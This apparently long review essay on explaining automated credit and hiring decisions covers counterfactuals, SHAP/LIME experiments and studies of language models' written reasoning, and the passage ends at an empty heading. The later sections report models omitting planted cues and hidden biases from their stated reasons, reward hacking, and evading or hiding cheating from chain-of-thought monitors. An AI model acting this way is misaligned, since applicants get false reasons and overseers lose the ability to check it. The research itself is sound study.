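Discrimination is the most favourable case for counterfactual explanations. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to challenge a rejection, even if race was not the main reason for it. But the search for the smallest change may never produce that sentence, and cannot if the program holds race fixed. Discrimination is harder to find when it depends on a combination of features. An applicant might still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex had been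 different, but have succeeded as a white man. With ten suspect features there are 1,023 combinations to check. An employer could also choose the counterfactuals that embarrass it least.

A model that is accurate in general can also be wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, the model would not have put you at high risk" would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see the mistake.

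Counterfactuals are least useful for finding clerical errors. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because it recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. She would notice the mistake if the bank happened to tell her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough and her true ratio was already lower, but not if it sent her a counterfactual about her savings. The bank could simply show her the data it holds and ask whether they are right.

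Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves, up to a fixed number. An applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her could change it and see whether the decision changes. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Since many people would not know what to ask, a case worker who understood the model and had seen earlier challenges would help them.

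With only three features, as in the loan example, a few queries would be enough, but they would not clear a model of suspicion, since Bilodeau and colleagues needed 20,000 runs for ten features. The proposal therefore suits people who already suspect something specific. It also requires the lender to have a model it can run, or a contract that obliges the vendor to run it.

### Górski's case for legal justification

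Górski doubts that better technical methods would solve the applicant's problem. He places the causes of a decision in the context of discovery and the reasons for it in the context of justification. SHAP and LIME deal with discovery, and mainly help developers find faults and improve models. A consumer who received their raw output, or even the source code, would still not know how it related to her circumstances or what she could argue. He calls this a "regulatory fiction" because the company formally complies with the transparency rules while the consumer gets nothing she can use.

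The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) makes the same distinction in *Deep opacity in AI*, between shallow opacity, where the institution could find out its reasons but does not share them, and standard opacity, where even the experts do not know how the system reached its output. A lender that bought a simple formula may itself face something like shallow opacity if the vendor will not explain how the formula works.

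A letter that met Górski's standard would argue from the facts, the lending policy and the law to the refusal, but the argument would have a gap where it relies on the 0.70. The lender can partly fill this gap by showing that the model predicts well and that the applicant's data are correct. It can check the data with her, but to show that the model predicts well it needs the vendor's test results or a long enough record of its own loans.

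The lender could also leave out the score and give reasons that played no part in the decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, supported by logical rules because such models sometimes invent facts. This would make both good and misleading letters easier to produce. Górski is right that an attribution alone does not justify a refusal, but his remedy needs a technical check that the stated reasons affected the outcome.

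### Whether anyone is owed an explanation

Everything so far assumes that organisations ought to explain their decisions. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to such explanations, whatever the law provides. In her account, a right must protect an important interest, be necessary for protecting it and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan around them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.

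Vredenburgh's main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency responsible for equal employment. She argues that most people with the same evidence would have done nothing, because they would not have known what the test was meant to measure or whether it was relevant to the job. To know that, they would have needed the employer's reasons for using it.

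She argues that decision-makers owe people the general rules, the reasons for them, information about what usually leads to success, and free expert help. She does not ask for a detailed account of each output. She points to an Australian system that sent mistaken welfare debt notices because it spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. Once the public knew the general method, people with irregular work could show that their notices were wrong without a separate explanation of each one.

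Critics object that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. Human decision-makers often cannot give the real reasons for their decisions, and companies and public bodies seldom disclose as much as advocates demand of algorithms. Müller attributes the charge of a double standard to Zerilli and colleagues. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Other critics, whom Huang and Grote discuss, doubt that laypeople could use the explanations. In earlier work, Grote and Paulo preferred to have independent institutions establish that models are safe, much as they do for medicines.

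Vredenburgh can answer the double-standard charge because the right she defends applies to any opaque bureaucracy, with or without software. The charge is also an argument for equal treatment. American lenders must give reasons for a refusal whether a loan officer or a model made it, so dropping the duty for models would create another double standard. Huang and Grote add that the critics' alternatives give the individual no role. Even if a regulator certified that a model is accurate for 95% of applicants, someone among the other 5% would still need a way to show that the model was wrong about them.

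The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Vredenburgh replies that many laws already require reasons, and that explanation tools are cheap and can give the weight of each criterion. She also accepts that organisations may explain a complex model through simpler rules that are only approximately true. The results of Bilodeau and colleagues weaken this reply, because the weight given to a criterion may not show how the model would respond to a change. Checking that explanations are true adds to their cost and requires access to the model. Vredenburgh accepts that some decisions are too important for opaque methods, and that an explanation achieves little where people cannot appeal.

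Philosophers and mathematicians cannot establish by argument how much checking would cost a lender or how often it would find a mistake, because both depend on the actual models and contracts. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that misleading attributions exist for any sufficiently flexible type of model, but a particular vendor's model may behave more like Model A than Model B. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a lender will reverse a refusal once an applicant proves it wrong by the lender's own standards, though a real lender may find it cheaper to ignore her.

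## Computer experiments on explanation methods

The most direct way to find out how explanation methods behave on trained models is to run several on the same prediction and compare the results. A refused applicant receives only one list of reasons, and if the methods disagree, its contents depend on which software the vendor chose.

### How far the methods agree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) began the systematic study of these disagreements. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction they influenced the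 prediction, so the researchers based their measures of disagreement on those.

Suppose one method ranks the reasons for a refusal as debts, a missed payment and income, and another ranks them as a missed payment, debts and length of credit history. Two of the three features appear on both lists, so the feature agreement is 0.67. No feature has the same position on both, so the rank agreement is 0.

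Krishna and colleagues ran six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. Two of the datasets describe people, one covering 4,937 American criminal defendants with seven features each and the other 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on the loan data. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods. In 86% of the responses, the person either used a rule of thumb, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

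*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that the most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities. Four of the six methods in the 2022 study use gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, whereas SHAP compares the person with a reference. The gradient for an applicant's debt could be close to zero while its SHAP value is −0.10, and both could be correct. The paper therefore proposes checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same reference and have run enough samples before reporting that they disagree. This is sound advice for researchers, but it does little for the applicant, who will not learn from the letter which quantity the vendor computed.

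*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME mostly pick the same features but order them differently. Across a whole credit dataset, the two methods shared eight of their ten leading features. But LIME ranked home ownership first while SHAP ranked it eleventh, and the correlation between their rankings of the eight shared features was only 0.43, which could be due to chance. A vendor that reports ten features would therefore give much the same list with either method, but one that reports only two to four, as American refusal letters do, might give a different list.

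*XALIGN* (2026) found that two versions of SHAP and LIME treated loan duration, loan amount and current-account status similarly in the German data. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one technique, but it does not show that the model learned a correct relationship. Because nobody knows the true reasons behind a prediction on real data, Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested explanation methods indirectly on income and credit-card records by removing the features each method ranked highest, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it predicted. The methods had similar results, and none was clearly best.

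### Commercial tools and 3,000 refused applicants

The experiment closest to a lender's situation tested tools that vendors sell. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, ran it with researchers at Stanford's business school. Its funders included Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth and JPMorgan Chase. Seven companies took part, six of them in the work on refusals. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the results but does not identify which company each belongs to.

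The researchers trained four models on a credit bureau's records of people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The two simple models were a logistic regression and a small neural network, with 44 features each. The two complex ones were a large neural network and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, with 652 features each. The researchers treated anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 10% as refused, and used the XGBoost model to draw a sample of 3,000 such people. Five companies used explanation tools to identify the four features that drove each refusal, and the researchers added four open-source versions of their own.

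Four of the nine tools used SHAP and picked the features that raised the predicted risk most. Two others used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their effect, whether it raised or lowered the risk, so a long credit history that helped an applicant could appear among the reasons for refusing her. The other three used LIME.

Blattner and colleagues had no list of true reasons to compare the explanations with, so they devised two checks. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features named in the explanation. If those features explained the refusal, the model should have refused the neighbour too. The complex models approved 4% of the neighbours when SHAP had picked the four most harmful features, 28% when LIME had picked them, and 33% when the four features were chosen at random. LIME's reasons were therefore barely more informative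 than randomly chosen ones.

In the other check, they improved the four named features and ran the model again. On the complex models, the predicted chance of default fell by 4 percentage points on average with the better SHAP tools, and 13% of applicants would have been approved. With LIME it rose by 1 point, and 3% would have been approved, compared with 2% for random features. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP, with 16% approved against 9%. This makes sense, because LIME fits a linear formula and logistic regression is close to one. Evidence that a vendor's tool works on a simple model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a complex one.

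The tools also differed in how often they gave an applicant the same reasons. The table shows the average number of reasons, out of four, that two tools had in common.

| Tools compared | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, similar features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two SHAP tools that pick the most harmful features | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Two LIME tools | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Any two of the nine | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

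Even the best tools agreed on fewer than half of the reasons for a complex model. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since one tool may name the change in all of an applicant's outstanding balances and another the change in her retail credit card balances. The last column sorts all the features into 14 categories, so that such pairs count as agreement. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) recommends thoughtful grouping for refusal letters, because it makes them more consistent and conveys more about the model. But grouping also raised the figure for LIME from 0.3 to 1.5, although LIME's reasons had been hardly better than random ones. With so few categories, two tools will often match by luck, so a lender should not take agreement between grouped reasons as evidence that either tool is right.

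The companies' other task was to find each applicant a realistic route to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. For the logistic regression, 80% of the proposed routes led to approval. For XGBoost, only 36% did, even though the routes averaged 62 changes per person. One tool reached 98% on XGBoost by proposing an average of 235 changes, too many for anyone to follow. About a quarter of the changes proposed for XGBoost were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real records. When a decision depends on hundreds of features, an applicant given four accurate reasons may still have no practical way to get the loan.

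A lender that buys its explanations from a vendor could run the neighbour test on its own files without knowing the model's formula, if it holds its applicants' feature values, their scores and the vendor's stated reasons. If many people who match a refused applicant on all her stated reasons got loans, something important is missing from those reasons. The other check requires the lender to be able to run the model. If the vendor supplies only a score and broad reason codes, the lender can't do either check.

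### Near-identical applicants and retrained models

A lender would have trouble defending its reasons for a decision if they changed whenever an applicant's details changed slightly. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested for this problem with a model that uses American census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. He kept the model fixed and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using six sets of bands, then explained the predictions for the same 120 people.

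The prediction changed sides for at most 5.8% of people, but the SHAP value for age changed substantially for 45% to 94%, depending on the bands, even though their prediction stayed on the same side. Part of that change may be faithful, since the model did receive a different age. The change in LIME's values for age exceeded LIME's own random variation in only two of the six cases, mainly because that variation was so large. When Patel ran LIME again with nothing changed, it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. The order of the features barely changed under either method, and the top three typically stayed the same. A letter that listed three reasons would therefore usually have stayed the same, but the numbers would have changed in a letter that gave one for each feature.

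Other tests of stability give opposite results for SHAP. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied SHAP and LIME to a neural network, using data on bank customers and home-equity loans. Both methods scored below 0.50, which the paper classes as highly unstable, and it dropped them from the rest of its analysis. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) scored SHAP above competing methods on decision trees and logistic regression. Both papers can be right, because they use different measures and models. A vendor that advertises its explanations as stable should therefore have to state what it measured.

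Retraining is a bigger problem, because lenders do it routinely and have little reason to prefer one version to another on accuracy. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), 100 credit-default models that differed only in their random starting numbers were nearly all between 79.3% and 79.8% accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data, again varying only the random starting numbers, and compared how they ranked the features. The order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and in the worst case it flipped about half the time. In simulated data, the instability grew as features became more closely correlated. Combining the rankings from about 25 models made them much steadier, but a combined ranking describes an average model rather than the particular one used to refuse the applicant.

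The reasons given for a prediction can also depend on the kind of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear formulas, because trees, unlike linear formulas, can represent features that act together. In one example, both models rate a defendant as high-risk, but one does so mainly because of his previous convictions and the other mainly because of his age.

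Thackshanaramana treats this as a lottery for the person concerned. Blattner and colleagues are rightly more cautious, because if two models have learned different patterns, a faithful method should report different reasons for each. The person still has a complaint, but it is about the choice of model. A lender that replaces its scorecard with decision trees could refuse the same applicant again for different reasons, and both refusal letters could be true. She may have spent the time in between working on the reasons given in the first letter.

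### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues ranked ten explanation methods by how well they might meet the AI Act's requirements. They asked ChatGPT to rate each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, then revised all the ratings based on the literature. They did not run the methods, so the study is not an experiment.

They read Article 86 as requiring three things. The explanation must be faithful, with no irrelevant features included and no relevant ones left out. It must be robust, which covers stability and, with half the weight, resistance to manipulation. It must also be short. Each rating is divided by five and averaged within its group, and the overall score is the average of the three groups. SHAP's ratings of 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness and 3 for brevity therefore become 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60, or 0.80 overall. The same formula gives these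 results for the methods in the loan example, with DiCE standing for counterfactual search:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking did not change. They did not vary the ratings, which matter more. If SHAP received 1 for stability instead of 4, to match the less favourable test above, its overall score would drop to 0.67 and Anchors would come first. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are also generous, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that its values may not reveal how a flexible model responds to a change.

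The researchers warn that a high score does not prove compliance. Article 86 also covers the deploying organisation's part in the decision, which no method can extract from the vendor's model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) points out that a model's owner can also deliberately make an explanation misleading, for example to conceal discrimination.

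### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Lenders could avoid many of these difficulties by using models that need no separate explanation, as Rudin recommended in 2019. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the same as the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong for some people. She also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate. She expected careful developers to get about the same accuracy from an interpretable model when the data consist of meaningful features in a table, as credit records do, partly because developers can see such a model's mistakes and correct them.

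In the comparison described earlier, an interpretable model's AUC came within 0.017 of an opaque one's, which largely supports her. The FinRegLab models look like stronger evidence against her. On real credit records, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, so XGBoost would correctly order about 51 more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. A lender with many customers would be reluctant to give up that difference.

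But XGBoost had 652 features and the logistic regression only 44, so the gap does not show how much performance is lost to interpretability alone. The small neural network used the same 44 features as the logistic regression and did worse, at 0.802. The researchers also spent less effort tuning the simple models. One company in the study submitted a model with 20 features, built by a proprietary method that it described as more interpretable. The report does not identify that model's result, but the lowest AUC among the six company models was 0.844, so it was within 0.027 of the best. It is unknown whether an outsider could follow the model.

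On this evidence, a lender can lose a meaningful amount of accuracy by using a plain logistic regression, but may lose little with a carefully built interpretable model. These figures may not hold for a particular lender, which would have to build both kinds of model on its own data to find out. A lender that buys a finished model can't do that, but it can ask the vendor how much less accurate the best interpretable version would be.

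### Real applicants and real lenders

None of these experiments could test whether a refusal was right. Of the 312,715 people in FinRegLab's training data, 142,033 had no recorded outcome, largely because lenders had turned them down. The accuracy figures are therefore based on people who got credit, although explanations matter most to people who were refused it.

The tests also used only applicants' records, so nobody followed the proposed routes to approval. Blattner and colleagues note that someone told to reduce her card balances might take out a personal loan to do it, which could cancel much of the benefit. The credit bureau had hidden the names of some features, so the tests did not turn the tools' output into sentences that an applicant would read. She may still not understand a reason that passes the neighbour test, and even if she does, it may be based on an entry in her file that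 belongs to somebody else.

The vendors knew that researchers were testing them, and several performed tasks they did not offer to clients at the time. A bank may use an older version of the same tool, leave its settings at the default or translate the output into reason codes that lose most of the detail. Tests of the software cannot measure how often banks do these things, or whether anyone at the bank would notice.

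## Tests of the reasons that language models give for their decisions

SHAP and LIME need many runs of a model for each applicant, and somebody still has to turn the numbers into sentences. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appears to need neither step. Organisations now use these models to screen applications and claims and to handle complaints. An employer, for example, can give a model a job application, ask whether to interview the applicant and receive a decision and reasons together. But the same model could write equally fluent reasons for the opposite decision, so fluency is no evidence that the reasons are true.

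### Where the written reasons come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. If the first word about an applicant is "Reject", the reasons come from later calculations, whose input is the application, the employer's instructions and the word "Reject". Training has adjusted the model to produce the kind of sentences that people write after such a word, but nothing in this procedure ensures that those sentences describe what produced it.

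Reasoning models write a long text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the decision. But the input also includes the application itself, so an applicant's name can lower her chances directly, without appearing in the chain of thought.

An organisation that forwards the model's explanation without checking it takes a legal risk, because the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and American lenders must name factors they actually considered.

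### Planting a cue

Blattner and colleagues had no list of true reasons to check SHAP and LIME against. Researchers can create one true reason themselves when they test a language model. They ask a question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

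Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. They added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cues, but their explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training led a model to exploit such cues for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

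Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose developers had published the weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models and was not reliably higher for larger ones. It was 79.4% when the cue was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when the cue was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

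These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in 2025. Young gives three possible causes: his cues were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company hosting the model may have updated it between the two tests. His second method of judging gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% for the first. A vendor that quotes a single faithfulness figure for its model therefore gives little information unless it also describes the test.

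The applicant usually sees only the final answer, which leaves out much more than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a cue had changed the answer:

| Where the cue appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The true rates of disclosure may be lower, because the researchers searched for keywords and a model can mention a cue without admitting that it made a difference. An employer that stores only the answer would still lose most of the evidence. It may have no choice, because developers can be reluctant to release raw reasoning. One reason, according to Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, is that competitors could use the text to train their own models.

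Most of these experiments put the cue in the user's message, but screening software is more likely to fetch a CV, an email or a company policy from a database. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, placed identical cues in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had returned. The cues indicated what the user would prefer to hear, for example on a political question. All 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring the answer when the cue came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary made it explicit. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them state it more often.

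Newer models may be harder to check in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In most of the tests behind OpenAI's warning, the researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so the results do not show how often it would leave something out of an ordinary hiring decision. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also reported growing difficulties, though Google described its newest model's reasoning as still legible and informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty cut the use of words related to cheating by 61%, but signs of cheating increased and the share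 of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Hiring and lending

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions that were more realistic than multiple-choice questions with planted answers, and they didn't decide in advance which cues to look for. They used 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. A language model looked at 30 cases from each set and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and seven other models decided on both.

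The researchers reported an attribute only if it passed two tests. Approvals had to differ between the versions by more than chance would explain, and the reasoning could cite the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Even a remark that the attribute was "not a factor" counted as citing it.

Claude Sonnet 4 was given two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one on the ground that the ratio of debt to income was an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the ground that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion as a reason, and either would have looked acceptable in a letter. A reviewer who read only one of them would have had nothing to question.

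That pair alone does not prove that religion changed the decision, because the model answered each version only once and might have answered differently on another try. The full set of 2,500 applications provides stronger evidence. The model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, roughly 90 more approvals, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

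Across the three tasks, the unmentioned attributes shifted approvals by about 1.5 to 6 points. Every gender difference favoured women, and every racial or ethnic difference favoured minority applicants. Some of the Gemma and Gemini models also favoured loan applicants who wrote in a formal tone or seemed more proficient in English. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that their edits may have changed more than the intended attribute, and that an unmentioned factor is not necessarily improper. Their method also misses some effects, since it detected only 85% of the cases in which they had secretly instructed a model to be biased. The seven models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but a lender could run the same test on whichever model it uses.

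In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short rationale for 2,484 CVs. Each CV came in twelve versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. Part of the difference came from adjectives and phrases that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they kept this wording the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter still gave men higher estimates. The measured tone of the rationales hardly changed, so an auditor who checked only the rationales would have missed the difference in salary estimates.

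The salary estimates favoured men, while the interview decisions in the other study favoured women. Different models and tasks could explain this, so an employer cannot assume that its own system has the bias found in either study.

A language model can also explain a decision that it did not make. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave 20 models the rules and facts of refused requests, including applications for housing, food aid and student aid. One family had too much in savings to qualify for public housing and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal, but Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the savings. Its explanation was true, but if the family brought their savings under the limit and applied again, the agency would refuse them again because of the home.

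In 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, a person who dealt with everything cited would have been refused again. The newest commercial models did much better. When a refusal had several reasons, 92% to 99% of their explanations named enough of them to make a different outcome possible. These and other reasoning models still often failed when four or more independent reasons applied. Asking for every rule behind the refusal instead of a short explanation helped every openly available model that had room to improve, and an agency can make that change by editing one sentence of its prompt.

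### When the reasoning is informative

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Emmons and colleagues (2025), whom Arcuschin and colleagues cite, argue that when a task is hard enough, the model cannot complete it without writing out intermediate steps, so some of the computation must happen in those steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) offers some support. It looked for reasoning steps that affected the answer and found that models often needed such steps when they had no cue. When a cue gave away the answer, there were far fewer of these steps, even in cases where the model would have reached the same answer without the cue.

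Deciding whether to interview someone is probably a task that doesn't require written reasoning, since a model can say yes or no to a CV without it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. The model may therefore not need long reasoning to assess an applicant, so an employer can take little reassurance from the argument from necessity.

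The best evidence in favour of models' explanations does not depend on necessity. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, staff turnover and other subjects. Other language models acted as the predictors, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

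(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 85% with one, their errors fall by a quarter and the score is 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model.

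But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. On the income task, this was about 1.4 times as likely when the second case differed in education and 1.25 times as likely when it differed in occupation, the two attributes an employer would most want explained accurately. Differences in sex or race did not raise the risk.

These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can describe a model's main criteria well enough to improve predictions while leaving out an attribute that changes 4 decisions in 100. Such an explanation helps people understand how the model usually decides, but it would not tell the four applicants affected that the attribute changed their decisions.

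Language models are often poor at identifying what change to an input would have altered their own decision. When *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for such changes, they tended to propose ones so large that they were bound to work. When they tried to propose small changes, these often failed to alter the decision. An employer that wants to tell an applicant what would have got her an interview should change the application and run the model again.

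### Reconstructing one rejected job application

To run the model again, the employer has to know exactly what it ran the first time. The model is usually hosted, meaning it runs on the vendor's computers and the employer's software sends it requests over the internet.

Suppose an employer uses a hosted model to screen applicants for a payroll job. The employer's software sends the model an applicant's CV, a prompt (the written instructions) and a page it has looked up in the company's hiring guide. The model returns a score of 68 out of 100 and the reason "limited experience with payroll software". The software deducts 5 points because the applicant has listed no payroll certificate, and it rejects her because her final score of 63 is below the cutoff of 65. A recruiter changes the reason to "we have chosen candidates with more relevant experience" and emails it to her. She spent two years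 caring for a parent and suspects that the gap in her employment counted against her.

Many companies would have stored only the model's input and output. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business systems often log these but leave out much of what shaped the result, including the instructions, the settings, the model version and the documents the software looked up. Companies often don't record the pass mark or later changes to the score either. In this case, the log would contain her CV, the score of 68 and the model's reason, but it would not explain the rejection, because 68 is above the pass mark.

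To reconstruct the decision, the employer needs the CV exactly as the software sent it, the model's full response and these records:

| Record | In the example | What the employer cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version on that date | Whether today's model is the one that scored her |
| Prompt | The full instructions, including any that the software added | What the model had to assess |
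| Retrieved documents | A guide page that says to prefer unbroken employment | Whether the gap could have counted against her |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit | How much her score could vary by chance |
| Threshold | 65 | Why 63 was too low |
| Later processing | 5 points off for having no certificate | How a 68 became a rejection |
| Human edits | The recruiter's new wording, with name and time | Who wrote the reason she received |

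The hiring guide deserves particular attention because the models that Gema and colleagues tested seldom acknowledged cues from retrieved documents. The employer should keep a copy of the page rather than just a link, since the page may later be revised.

The employer can now test the possible reasons. Because the score varies, it runs each version of the application 20 times and takes the average. Suppose it gets these results:

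| Change | Average score | After the deduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 63 | Reject |
| More experience with payroll software | 69 | 64 | Reject |
| No gap in employment | 74 | 69 | Interview |
| Gap kept, sentence about unbroken employment deleted from the guide | 74 | 69 | Interview |

The model's stated reason had almost no effect on the result. The gap did affect it, but only because of a sentence in the employer's own guide, so the employer cannot blame the vendor. The certificate also mattered, because without the deduction she would have kept her 68 and passed. Neither the model's paragraph nor the recruiter's email mentioned the gap or the certificate.

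Suppose also that 6 of the 20 runs on the unchanged application gave a score of 70 or more. She would have got an interview in those six, with the same CV, model and rules. The employer could reasonably treat her as a borderline case and have a person assess her application, as it might when equally accurate models disagree about someone.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Part of the variation arises because the software often picks tokens at random from the likelier ones. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely token. Setting it to zero reduces the variation, but some vendors do not let customers change the temperature, and Arunkumar V had to test the newest commercial models without that control. A single rerun, whether it produces another rejection or an invitation, therefore does not show whether the first decision was correct.

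Vendors also update or replace hosted models, as Piernot points out, so a system that an employer tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. OpenAI notes in its system card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. The employer therefore needs the identifier of the exact version that scored an applicant, if the vendor provides one, as well as a product name such as "GPT-6 Astra".

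Even complete records are of limited use once the vendor has withdrawn that version of the model. The employer can still show the applicant the deduction, the threshold and the sentence in the guide, which are all its own. But it can no longer test how the gap affected her score unless its contract requires the vendor to keep the old version available. A test on the replacement would only show how the replacement scores her.

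## Studies of people who receive or use explanations

An employer that keeps complete records can work out why it rejected an applicant and tell her accurately. She and the member of staff who reviews her complaint still have to understand the explanation and notice any errors in it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with invented cases. In a smaller study, researchers asked lawyers whether the standard explanations would satisfy the GDPR.

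### People subject to decisions

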